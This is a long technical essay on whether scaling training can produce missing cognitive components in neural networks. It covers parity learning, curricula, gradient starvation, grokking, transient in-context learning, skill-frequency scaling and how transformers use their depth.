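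A transformer learned the ring task easily when its training included the correct steps, which traced a path from one marked point until it reached the other or came back to the start. But it didn't necessarily learn a general method. After training on paths of six steps, it failed on paths of twelve, even though both inputs had 24 points. Letting the model see only the question and its latest step fixed this, because it then had to learn a rule for going from one step to the next. With this format, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 or 55 bits.

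Supplying the correct intermediate steps requires knowing them already, whereas supplying easier examples of the same kind of task requires less knowledge. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) describes training transformers on functions applied one after another, each taking the previous one's output as its input. A five-layer transformer learned to apply sixteen in a row when it was trained first on single functions and then on chains of 2, 4, 8 and 16. In a second experiment, a network trained on an unordered mixture of chains of 1, 2 and 4 also learned the task, whereas one trained only on chains of 4 learned nothing. The easy examples had to be in the data but did not have to come first. The experiments used the same architecture and starting weights as the paper's proofs, so the results may be less clear-cut for ordinary transformers.

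The easier examples can also come from different tasks that share parts with the hard one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, gave networks 64 bits that contained four groups of four relevant bits. Extra bits indicated which of five tasks to do, either computing the parity of one of the four groups or computing the parity of all sixteen relevant bits. Out of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the sixteen-bit parity within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the sixteen-bit parity learned it within two billion examples.

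There are about 5 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. A network that has learned the four small parities can get the large one by taking the parity of their results. This takes another layer, and networks with two hidden layers learned the sixteen-bit task much faster than networks with one. But Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that many specialised systems learn well from narrow data. A self-driving car, for example, does not need to train on a large collection of text.

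This experiment supports the argument for scale when larger training runs also bring more varied data. Two billion examples of the hard task were not enough to learn it, but a broader mixture usually was, with far fewer examples. If large runs mostly repeat the same kinds of problem, the parity result gives little reason to expect that they will find what smaller runs missed. But larger runs usually do take in more varied data, which may include examples of prerequisite skills that nobody identified in advance.

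### Whether cognition is like parity

Evolution is strong evidence that the components of human cognition are not built like a large parity. In Valiant's model, parity functions are not evolvable. If planning had been worthless until the last of twenty parts was in place, natural selection would have had little chance of producing it. Barring extraordinary luck, the human components had simpler forms that were useful in the environments where they evolved.

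Ordinary data also differs from the uniformly random bits that make parity so hard. Barak and colleagues cite several papers in which networks learned parities efficiently from other kinds of input. Suppose that ten bits are relevant and each is a 1 nine times out of ten. A learner that knows none of them can be right 55% of the time by always giving the more common answer. Knowing five raises this to 66%, and knowing nine raises it to 90%, so here every relevant bit it finds improves its predictions. Things in the world tend to be correlated, and a learner can often use those correlations to get partway to an answer.

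The same intermediate steps may not exist in text. In Avida, whether the hardest function evolved depended on what else the environment rewarded. An animal that remembers slightly better where it found food will eat slightly better, and some human abilities may have grown out of many such small gains. A model that predicts text gets no such reward for remembering a place. It may improve its predictions by learning how people usually describe finding their way, which requires much less than navigating does. Benson-Tilsen's complaint that published discoveries leave out the false starts raises a similar concern about the later steps.

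Text also contains intermediate steps that evolution lacked, in children's books, textbooks that begin with easy exercises, and solutions worked out line by line. People wrote much of this material to make hard skills easier to learn. For mathematics and programming, it may provide a better sequence of steps than any natural environment does. Training on text is most likely to miss abilities that people use but can't explain, and abilities they acquired before they could read.

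The evidence from evolution doesn't extend to components that no animal has. Some useful functions may have no simpler forms that are also useful, in which case evolution and gradient descent would both miss them. Humans can't read a well-encrypted message by looking at it either. Barak and colleagues leave open how often real tasks, such as writing programs, contain smaller problems that resemble parity. The answer matters more for abilities beyond the human range than for abilities that people have and models lack.

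### Starting with a learner already inside

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a theorem that seems to contradict all these limits. If some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, then there is a network of polynomial size that reaches almost the same accuracy when stochastic gradient descent trains it on one example at a time. This includes parity. The designer doesn't need to know which function in the class the network will have to learn.

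The proof depends on a specially built starting network that uses gradient descent only to store examples in its weights. The network then runs a learning algorithm on those examples, which its designer built into the starting weights. For parity, that algorithm could be Gaussian elimination.

Large batches get in the way of this. Abbe and Sandon proved that for a random parity of $k$ bits, when the gradients contain some noise,

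$$\text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples in a batch, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $J$ is the total size of the updates that the network would receive if its labels were random. If the batch and the number of candidates are both large enough compared with $J/\sigma$, the network can do barely better than guessing, whatever its starting weights. With one example per batch, the bound places no limit on the network's accuracy.

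The theorem shows that small correlations in the gradient do not prove that every form of gradient descent must fail at parity. The 2017 argument proves failure only with further assumptions, such as small errors in the gradients the learner receives. But the theorem is not evidence that ordinary training escapes the limits. Ordinary networks start with random weights, and Abbe and colleagues explicitly exclude specially built networks from their conjecture about leaps. For scale to supply a missing component, a search would still have to find the starting network, which is the hardest part.

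Pretraining may supply a few of the missing intermediate steps. If a pretrained language model has learned Gaussian elimination from textbooks, someone could tell it in a prompt that the problem is a parity and give it sixty error-free examples of 50 bits each. The model could then find the relevant bits by writing out the algebra or running a short program, since eliminating 50 unknowns takes on the order of 100,000 simple operations. No gradient would have to detect a correlation of 0.00001, because the model would have learned the method from text in which each step was useful for prediction. It could do this only because mathematicians had already discovered elimination and written it down, and nobody has written down a comparable method for forming new concepts.

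## How circuits compete during training

A component can fail to form even when useful steps lead to it, because all the circuits in a network learn from the same errors. Once simple circuits have corrected most of an error, little remains to push the weights towards a better circuit.

### How a shortcut uses up the signal

In a yes-or-no task with the usual cross-entropy loss, each example pushes the network's output towards the right answer with a force equal to one minus the probability the network already gives that answer. The force is 0.5 when that probability is 50%, but only 0.001 when it is 99.9%, regardless of which circuit produced the answer.

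Imagine that the network has learned a shortcut that is right on a share $q$ of the examples, and that it trusts the shortcut exactly that much. A component that would always be right then gets an average push of

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

The first term comes from the examples that the shortcut gets right, and the second from those it gets wrong. The push is 0.5 with a useless shortcut ($q = 0.5$), 0.039 with one that is right 98% of the time, and 0.002 with one that is right 99.9% of the time. This last push is 250 times weaker than with the useless shortcut, and half of it comes from the one example in a thousand on which the shortcut fails. So a shortcut that sometimes fails delays the learning of the component, but a long enough training run might make up for the delay. If the shortcut never fails, the push shrinks towards zero as the network grows more confident.

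*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It considers inputs with two features that indicate the same class, one always present and the other only sometimes. The frequent feature slows the learning of the rare one because every example that contains the rare feature also contains the frequent one.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the groups, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard remedies for overfitting all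 failed to restore the curve.

They also proved a version of this for very wide networks that sort inputs into two classes. If two features overlap in the data, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one.

The effect on photographs was large. The researchers trained a network to tell blond hair from dark in about 162,000 pictures of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. The network was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% on its worst group, the blond men. Presumably it had learned to use signs of sex as a clue to hair colour.

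As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose penalising large outputs instead of large weights. This stops the network from becoming very confident based on one feature, so some error remains for other features to reduce. With a variant of the penalty, accuracy on the worst group rose to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.6%.

In another test, a network had to classify handwritten digits by whether they were below 5. The colour of the digit matched the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only shape could not exceed 75% accuracy. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. The network trained with the penalty still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks were right 9.4% of the time, but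 the one trained with the penalty was less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

This second test is a little unfair to ordinary training, because colour was the better guide in the training images and nothing in them indicated that this would change. The researchers also used the test images to choose the strength of the penalty, which they acknowledge is not possible in general.

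Pezeshki and colleagues borrow a thought experiment that bears more directly on missing components. A network studies a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It can bring the loss to zero either by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. It will normally learn to follow the arrows, and training then gives it no further push to learn chess, even though adding the arrows removed no information from the book. A bigger network would do the same. Someone who tested networks of many sizes on unmarked positions might conclude that gradient descent can't learn chess, when it could have done so from the same book without the arrows.

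Few shortcuts work throughout ordinary text. A phrase that gives away the answer in one document is missing from the next, and each time a shortcut fails, training again pushes the model somewhat towards a better circuit. But larger models can also find shortcuts that smaller ones miss. For example, a bug in training code sometimes leaks a faint trace of the next token into the input. Small models lack the capacity to exploit the leak, so nobody notices it, and then a large model learns to use the trace and gets worse at everything else.

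Starvation can also be useful, because neglecting weaker features protects the network from overfitting when the strongest features in the training data also hold in the cases people care about. Starvation is a problem for a component only when something easier to learn predicts the same training examples almost as well.

### When the general circuit wins

Competition sometimes favours the circuit that works on new examples. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Much later, with no change to its data, it starts to get the new ones right. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, think a general circuit takes over from memorisation because it can produce the same output with smaller weights.

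Their main task was addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap round to 0 after 112, much as hours do on a clock. A small transformer can store the answers it has seen or compute them with a method based on trigonometry. Training minimised the sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The second term, called weight decay, penalises large weights. When every training answer is right, the network can still lower the first term by making its outputs larger, which makes it more confident. But larger outputs need larger weights, so training shifts weight towards the circuit that produces larger outputs for the same amount of weight. Varma and colleagues call this circuit more efficient.

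In the simplest case, two circuits each produce output in proportion to their weights. If one produces twice as much output per unit of weight, the mixture that reaches a given total output with the smallest sum of squared weights gets four-fifths of it from that circuit and one-fifth from the other. In circuits with several layers, doubling all the weights more than doubles the output, so the more efficient circuit can end up producing all of it.

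The amount of data determines which circuit is more efficient. Memorisation needs more weight for every example it stores, whereas a general rule covers new examples without extra weight. For very small datasets, memorising is more efficient. There should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, and above it training should favour the general circuit.

To test this, the researchers trained some networks on random labels, so that they could only memorise, and compared them with networks that had almost purely the general circuit. As the dataset grew, only the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same output.

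The theory also predicted that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of its original data. Nobody had reported this effect before, but it appeared in experiments. As predicted, accuracy on the remaining examples dropped sharply around a critical dataset size that did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Near that size, the memorising and generalising circuits can both contribute to the network's output. At least 6 of 200 runs settled at middling accuracy on new examples, including one at 83%.

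This partly answers speck1447's worry about large circuits. A larger general circuit uses more weight, so it takes more examples before training favours it over memorisation. If storing an example takes one unit of weight and the general circuit takes 2,000, then training favours the general circuit above 2,000 examples, and a circuit ten times as large above 20,000. On this account, there is no fixed size beyond which training stops favouring general circuits, provided that the data keep growing and the same circuit applies to them.

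But efficiency determines which circuit wins only once both exist. It does not explain how the general circuit forms while memorisation is already removing nearly all the training error, and Varma and colleagues leave open why general circuits grow slowly. The delay before grokking also grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. Training may therefore stop before the general circuit replaces the memorising one, even if it would have done so eventually.

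The theory has other limits. Grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, though more slowly, so something else must also favour general circuits. Modular addition is also unusual in having nothing between memorisation and a perfect rule. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many kinds of circuit that vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. A circuit that handles most cases would then compete with one that handles them all, and switching to the more general one would improve efficiency less.

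### A circuit that appears and then fades

A model can also lose a general ability during training. In 2023 Singh and others reported that in-context learning sometimes disappears if training goes on long enough. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced this in a two-layer, attention-only transformer, which is small enough to analyze in detail (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025).

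The network received two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character to label. The third character was always of the same kind as one of the first two. There were 12,800 kinds, and each kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore either find the matching character in its input and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or memorise the label for each kind.

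The researchers told these strategies apart by swapping the two labels. A network that copies the label beside the matching character will give the swapped label, while one that relies on memory will give the old one. Early in training the network mostly copied. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences it had both strategies, and it relied steadily more on memory until memory dominated.

The winning strategy combined memorization with copying. The network stored each character's label in its weights and answered by copying that label from the input, wherever it appeared. It was correct 98.7% of the time when the input contained the right label but no matching character, and barely better than chance when the label was missing too.

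The two strategies used largely the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it to the output. They differed in the first layer. For in-context learning, the first layer attaches information about each character to the label that follows it, so that the second layer can find the label by its character. For the hybrid strategy, each position in the first layer attends mainly to itself. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost as before. So the network lost in-context learning because its first layer changed, and it still had most of the parts that in-context learning uses.

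According to Singh and colleagues, this sharing also explains why in-context learning appeared at all. It couldn't emerge quickly by itself. It depended on a second layer that both strategies could use, which the hybrid strategy was building as it slowly developed. The hybrid eventually replaced in-context learning, but if it had formed faster, in-context learning might never have appeared.

In the original task, the matching character was a different drawing of the same symbol. When the two drawings were identical, the hybrid lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted.

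Weight decay may matter as well. Varma and colleagues note that in the 2023 experiments, in-context learning faded without weight decay but stayed strong with it. They suggest that in-context learning is a general circuit and so needs only small weights, as in grokking, but they did not test this.

We shouldn't expect large language models to lose in-context learning in the same way. The network in this experiment could memorise all 12,800 fixed labels and then answer everything from memory, but text keeps introducing new characters, variable names and definitions that no amount of memory can cover. The experiment is more useful as a warning that results depend on when a network is tested. A test early in training would have found in-context learning, but someone who tested only the finished network would have concluded that this training never finds it.

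### Skills in order of use

A language model learns many skills at once, and they compete both for its capacity and to reduce the same error. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, a network learns discrete skills in order of how often they are used, so it learns rare ones later.

Let the share of tokens that need the $k$-th most common skill be $f_k = k^{-(1+\alpha)}/Z$, where $Z$ is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Assume that learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount, $\Delta$, on every token that needs it. A network that has learned the first $n$ skills is then left with a removable loss of

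$$L - E = \Delta\sum_{k>n} f_k \;\approx\; \frac{\Delta}{Z}\int_n^{\infty} k^{-(1+\alpha)}\,dk \;=\; \frac{\Delta}{\alpha Z}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

If each skill takes up about the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the size of the network, so the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power $-\alpha$.

Limited data give a different exponent. Suppose the network has to meet a skill $\tau$ times to learn it. In $d$ tokens the $k$-th skill comes up $d f_k$ times, so the last skill it learns is the one for which $d f_n = \tau$. Solving for $n$ gives

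$$n \propto d^{\,1/(1+\alpha)} \quad\text{and}\quad L - E \propto d^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

Under these assumptions, with $\alpha = 0.3$, a skill that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as much data and about 35 times as many parameters, or around 3,500 times as much compute. The 2,500-fold increase in compute that Nesov forecast would reach skills about 80 times rarer than the rarest ones that models of GPT-4's size learned. That is substantial progress, but a component of cognition that is needed a million times less often to predict text would still be far out of reach.

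A component's place in the learning order depends only on how much it reduces the loss, not on how valuable it is to people. A way of thinking that leads to new theorems might lower the loss on only a few lines of a few papers.

Starvation can delay a component further. The $\Delta$ in the equation is how much a skill lowers the loss of a network that already has all the other skills. For example, a component might lower the loss on certain tokens by 2 if the network had learned nothing else about them. If rules of thumb have already lowered that loss by 1.9, the component can lower it by only another 0.1, and it moves back in the learning order as if it were 20 times rarer.

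Developers can make a network learn a skill sooner by choosing different data. If they raise the share of tokens that need the skill from one in a billion to one in a million, the network needs a thousand times less data to learn it. With the same value of $\alpha$, it also needs about 200 times fewer parameters, because about 200 times fewer skills come before this one. For that one skill, the change has the same effect as using 200,000 times as much compute. This gives AI companies a strong reason to pay experts for worked solutions to hard problems, and it may be why small recent models are better at mathematics than much larger old ones.

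But someone has to recognise the skill and find or write examples that need it. People can do this for integration by parts, but it is much harder for an ability that nobody can describe, which is the kind of component sceptics tend to have in mind. Better data may help by accident if the experts' solutions depend on that ability.

The theory also assumes that a network will learn any skill that appears often enough in its training data. Computing the parity of many bits is a counterexample. A shortcut that never fails on the training data can also indefinitely prevent a network from learning a skill, however often examples involve that skill. The quanta model is therefore better at explaining why a learnable skill is learned late than at showing that a network will eventually learn every missing skill.

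### How many parts chance can assemble

speck1447 expected training to stop favouring circuits past a certain size for "combinatorial reasons", without spelling them out. A simple calculation illustrates how such a limit could arise. The numbers are invented, and the calculation is not a model of any real network.

Say that a circuit has $m$ parts and does nothing useful until all of them are in place. The network has $W$ places where such a circuit could start, and at each place every part is present by chance with probability $p$, independently of the others. The expected number of complete circuits is $Wp^m$, so the network can expect at least one when

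$$m \;\le\; \frac{\ln W}{\ln(1/p)}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and a billion starting places, the largest expected circuit has nine parts. A thousandfold increase in $W$ raises that to twelve. Doubling the number of layers at most doubles the number of starting places of a given kind, which adds less than a third of a part. This fits speck1447's remark that stacking more layers would not help.

The limit nearly vanishes if every part is useful as soon as it appears. Training can then find one part, keep it and look for the next. Each part takes an average of $1/p$ trials, so the total falls from

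$$\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{m} \quad\text{to about}\quad \frac{m}{p}$$

For twelve parts with $p = 0.1$, that is a trillion trials in the first case and 120 in the second. Even if the circuit becomes more useful only with every third part, it takes four stages of about a thousand trials each, or 4,000 in all. The number of trials depends far more on the size of the largest step than on the size of the finished circuit, as it did for the staircase functions.

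Real training looks more like the second case than the first. Gradient descent strengthens any connection that helps even slightly, so parts don't have to turn up by chance. Varma and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that, in modular addition, the general circuit grows smoothly during training, long before the network does well on new examples. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the hybrid strategy produced a layer that another strategy could use.

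An intermediate stage in building a circuit is useful only if it improves the network as it is at that moment. Half a planning circuit might help a network that knows nothing about chess, but it may add nothing to one that has already memorised good replies to thousands of common positions, because it finds good moves only where the memorised replies are already good. Shortcuts can therefore eliminate useful intermediate stages that the task would otherwise provide. The network must then go in one step from memorised replies to a planner good enough to beat them.

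This seems the most plausible form of speck1447's intuition. On this view, the limit depends more on the data than on the architecture. If memorised replies fail in enough training positions, the half-circuit becomes useful again and training can again improve it in small steps. More varied problems might provide enough of those positions, which adding layers won't do.

### Shallow circuits and deep ones

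speck1447 later turned the intuition into a broader description of language models. They have a high proportion of fast, shallow circuits that memorise, while people have a high proportion of slow, deep ones that generalise. Moving from the first kind to the second takes something like a phase change, as when water freezes, and transformers are worse at it than human brains. So they make up the difference with enormous amounts of data.

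After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, speck1447 was more convinced that cognition has separate parts, and expected existing methods to bring improvement but no sudden jumps or general superintelligence. But speck1447 also gave a "maybe 20%" chance that more of the same training will eventually make the models bright, though they would probably still have bottlenecks and not surpass people at everything.

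Other LessWrong contributors also picture a language model as a very large collection of shallow circuits that can use one another's outputs. This would explain why a model with so much knowledge can still make elementary mistakes, since it would have no deeper understanding to rely on when no circuit fits the case.

The small experiments only partly support this idea. A shallow circuit can still be general, as was the trigonometric circuit that Varma and colleagues studied in a one-layer transformer, which was perfectly general. In the characters experiment, however, a shallower circuit did replace a deeper one. In-context learning of that kind typically uses two layers in sequence, but Singh and colleagues found that a one-layer network can learn the hybrid strategy that replaced it.

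A single phase change across a whole language model is hard to reconcile with the account of grokking. Varma and colleagues expect a sharp switch only where no circuits of intermediate generality exist. A model might switch to a general circuit for arithmetic at one point in training and for tracking characters in a story at another, while many other abilities improve gradually. The proportion of general circuits would then rise gradually as the data grew.

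Large and varied data should favor general circuits, because one general circuit can then replace thousands of specialized ones. But this holds only if the situations in the data share a structure that one circuit can capture. If a new kind of situation has little in common with the rest, adding another specialized circuit is more efficient, and a larger model has room for it.

Extra size can therefore work against generality. A network with little capacity has to use it efficiently, while one with plenty can keep its special circuits alongside a general one, or never develop the general one. Weight decay and similar pressures partly counteract this. Nobody has measured the balance across a whole frontier model, and speck1447's 20% is a judgment made without that measurement.

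Shallow circuits may be enough for more tasks than they seem. People also rely on rules of thumb for most of what they do. In a chain of thought, one shallow circuit can build on text that another helped produce. Training then needs to produce circuits that combine well, which is possible without any single circuit that a person would call deep.

### A proposal to change the competition

Everything so far concerns training roughly as companies do it now. The essayist Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that a different way of training might produce networks that generalise as people do, though he calls the proposal speculative.

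He starts with several puzzles. A language model can reproduce a page of text after a single pass, which almost no person can, yet people learn from far less data and are much harder to fool with slightly altered images. Even GPT-2 seems to have been better than people at predicting the next token, although it was far worse at almost everything else. One would expect this if a model can reach a low loss by learning a huge number of shallow regularities. Another puzzle is that GPT-3 has around 0.1 trillion parameters, while loose estimates give the human brain the equivalent of 100 trillion.

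Gwern's explanation is that current language models minimise variance and human brains minimise bias. Variance is error from depending too much on the particular examples a learner happened to see, bias is systematic error from its assumptions, and reducing one tends to increase the other. On this view, people are forgetful and ignorant for the same reason that they generalise well.

He would train extremely large networks on small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets, with very large gradient steps. A memorised answer tends to depend on precise settings of the weights, so large steps would keep erasing it. The steps would throw the network from one region of possible weights to another (hence "catapulting") until it landed in a broad region where a general solution survives them. The network would memorise little and perform badly until near the end of training.

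In the terms of Varma and colleagues, weight decay penalizes circuits for large weights, and the proposed large steps would penalize them for fragility. A component that loses out to other circuits under current training might win out under this proposal, with no change of architecture. Existing scaling laws would be a poor guide to whether it could, since they describe networks trained in the ordinary way.

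The same theory also gives a reason for doubt. Memorising is most efficient on a small dataset, and below the critical size training favours it over the general circuit. Gwern's proposal works only if the filtering and the large steps outweigh that advantage. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, raising and lowering the step size in cycles, and then testing them on arithmetic, small images and inputs designed to mislead. A smaller trial would be cheaper but less informative, because the proposal implies that a network of ordinary size might fail even if the idea is correct.

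## Whether deeper networks build longer computations

speck1447's intuition makes a prediction that researchers can check. If training stops favouring circuits past a certain size however many layers there are, a deeper network should use its extra layers for something other than longer computations.

Each layer of a transformer reads the vector for a token, computes an update and adds it to that vector, so the vector is a running total of the updates. Anyone with the weights can measure the size of each update, skip a layer or swap two neighbouring layers. If a later layer builds on an earlier layer's result, skipping the earlier one should change what the later one computes. If hardly anything changes, the two layers are probably working independently.

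### Half a network for fine adjustments

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied these methods mainly to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Most of their tests used ten grade-school maths problems, because earlier studies had found that removing layers harms performance most in mathematics. In the first half of the network, each update was a fairly steady fraction of the running total. Around the middle the updates shrank sharply, and they grew again only in the last few layers.

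Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. Skipping a second-half layer affected the prediction of the next token just as much, but it had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens, so the second half doesn't seem to produce intermediate results that later passes reuse. The researchers also read off a provisional prediction at every layer, and from the middle onwards it moved steadily towards the final one. The second half apparently mainly adjusts the probabilities of the next token.

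They then asked whether harder problems use more layers. For each layer $\ell$ they measured $e_\ell$, the average effect of skipping it on later layers at later tokens, and computed

$$\text{depth score} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

which is the average position of the layers that matter. One set of questions required different numbers of hops, meaning steps from one fact to the next. Another set contained competition mathematics graded by difficulty. With 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with the number of hops or with the difficulty. The mathematics result is weaker than it looks, because the solutions in that dataset spell out their steps. A harder problem may need more text without needing more depth at any one token.

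The researchers compared two separately trained models, the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they fitted a linear map that predicted the deep model's vectors from the shallow model's. Layers at the same relative height matched best, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. The deep model looked like a stretched version of the shallow one that took smaller steps. If it had put new computations on top of the old ones, its upper layers should have had no good match in the shallow model.

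Even the best match can be poor, and the part that the map fails to predict might contain something new. The same study also found pairs of layers that build on each other, including some that form the kind of circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a word and copies what followed it. Among 132 open models, deeper ones tended to perform better, even after the researchers controlled for other factors related to scale. So the extra layers are useful, even if they don't lengthen the computation.

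### Averaging instead of composing

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues think that most layers reduce error by averaging. Suppose each of $\ell$ layers estimates the same quantity, with independent errors of variance $v$. The average then has an error variance of $v/\ell$. Close to its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depth can remove should be proportional to $1/\ell$.

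They fitted about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of scaling, with an equation that separates depth from width:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{m^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\ell^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{d^{\gamma}}$$

Here $m$ is the width of the network, $\ell$ the number of layers and $d$ the number of training tokens. The fitted value of $\beta$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, which is consistent with averaging. If the layers were instead taking ever finer steps along a smooth path, in theory $\beta$ would be about 3 once training had converged. The equation was off by only 0.4% on average, but Liu and colleagues proposed its form instead of deriving it, and other mechanisms might give the same exponent.

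They also looked inside the Pythia models, a family of open models of different sizes. In Pythia-410m, the middle layers turned the vectors by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models each turn was smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and successive turns went in almost unrelated directions. This looks more like many noisy estimates than a series of stages.

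A toy experiment suggests why. Small student networks of 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When each teacher layer had its own random weights, the students' loss fell as $1/\ell$. When the teacher's layers were identical, the target could be broken into smooth steps, and the exponent $\beta$ rose to nearly 3 after long training. The students had the same architecture and training method in both cases, so the function they had to learn determined how they used their layers.

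Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, found the same law in small attention models that had to find the two most relevant examples in the input and average their labels. They split the loss exactly into

$$L = S + \frac{D}{\ell}$$

where $S$ is the error that all the layers share and $D$ measures how much their errors differ. More layers shrink only the second term. In their main model, though, every layer reads the same fixed context and the outputs simply add up, so the layers could hardly do anything but average. The experiment therefore explains how averaging gives $1/\ell$ better than it explains why a network that could build on its own results would average instead. Versions closer to a standard transformer showed similar signs.

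If this account is right, doubling the number of layers halves the depth-limited part of the loss without making any computation longer. Scaling laws can then hold even if no new kind of circuit appears.

But averaging does not rule out stages. Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12b the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" and traced how it produced "Seattle". One group of layers retrieved information about the Space Needle, and a later group extracted the city. The layers within each group may average while the groups work in sequence. If so, adding layers mostly makes the groups larger. These measurements also average over ordinary text, so they would not reveal a long computation that helps with one token in a million.

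### A side effect of layer normalisation

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that the architecture is why deep layers contribute little. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested each altered model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing a single deep layer, particularly one beyond the 18th, often made almost no difference to the score. In the last third of Llama 2 13B, the vectors hardly changed direction from one layer to the next.

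Their explanation concerns layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current language models normalise the input to each layer but not the running total, an arrangement called Pre-LN. Each layer adds an update of roughly standard size to a total that keeps growing. If every layer adds an unrelated vector of length 1, the total after 100 layers has a length of about 10, and layer 101 changes it by about a tenth of its length. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives this kind of growth, in which variance is proportional to the number of layers. Sun and colleagues show that variance can grow at rates up to exponential, in which case deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged.

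They propose multiplying the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, which slows the growth of the total. In a small model, this cut the variance after the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.50 instead of 2.69, a large improvement for such a simple change. In a 130-million-parameter model, removing deep layers did more harm with the scaling than without it, which suggests that the scaling had made those layers more useful.

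It is less clear that the fix makes networks use their depth. In the example with vectors of length 1, if updates shrink as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, layer 101 changes the total by about 4%, less than before. Training can compensate by adjusting the weights, but it might not. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested the same fix with three measures of depth use and found no discernible benefit. The fix seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs at up to 512 layers, each at its own best learning rate. Models with the $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ fix got worse beyond 96 layers, and ordinary Pre-LN models stopped improving after 256. DeepNet, an older design for very deep transformers, and the paper's own new design kept improving up to 512. A falling loss at 512 layers shows that training still works at that depth, but averaging alone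 could lower the loss.

The older arrangement, Post-LN, normalises the running total after each layer. Sun and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in where they applied normalisation. In the Post-LN model, the deep layers mattered and the early ones were dispensable. BERT-Large, an older Post-LN model, showed the same pattern. So the placement of the normalisation clearly affects which layers a model uses, but it seems to have less effect on how many. Post-LN is also hard to train at scale, and *KiteNorm* (2026) proposes limiting the variance inside the network to make it easier.

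### Questions with a hidden middle step

A model can show longer computation by answering a multi-step question without writing down the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model has to find the year and then the host. It might also answer correctly because the actress's name and "United States" often occur in the same documents, so Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

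*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided such shortcuts by teaching Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. No training document could have linked those questions to their answers, so the success is good evidence that language models sometimes carry out two steps in sequence, though the failure with two invented facts shows that the ability is fragile.

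Where a model stores facts may explain part of the fragility. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that models often retrieve the intermediate fact correctly, but the higher layers don't use it. This could happen if the model stores the second fact only in lower layers, which the computation has already passed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models handle the hops in successive layers.

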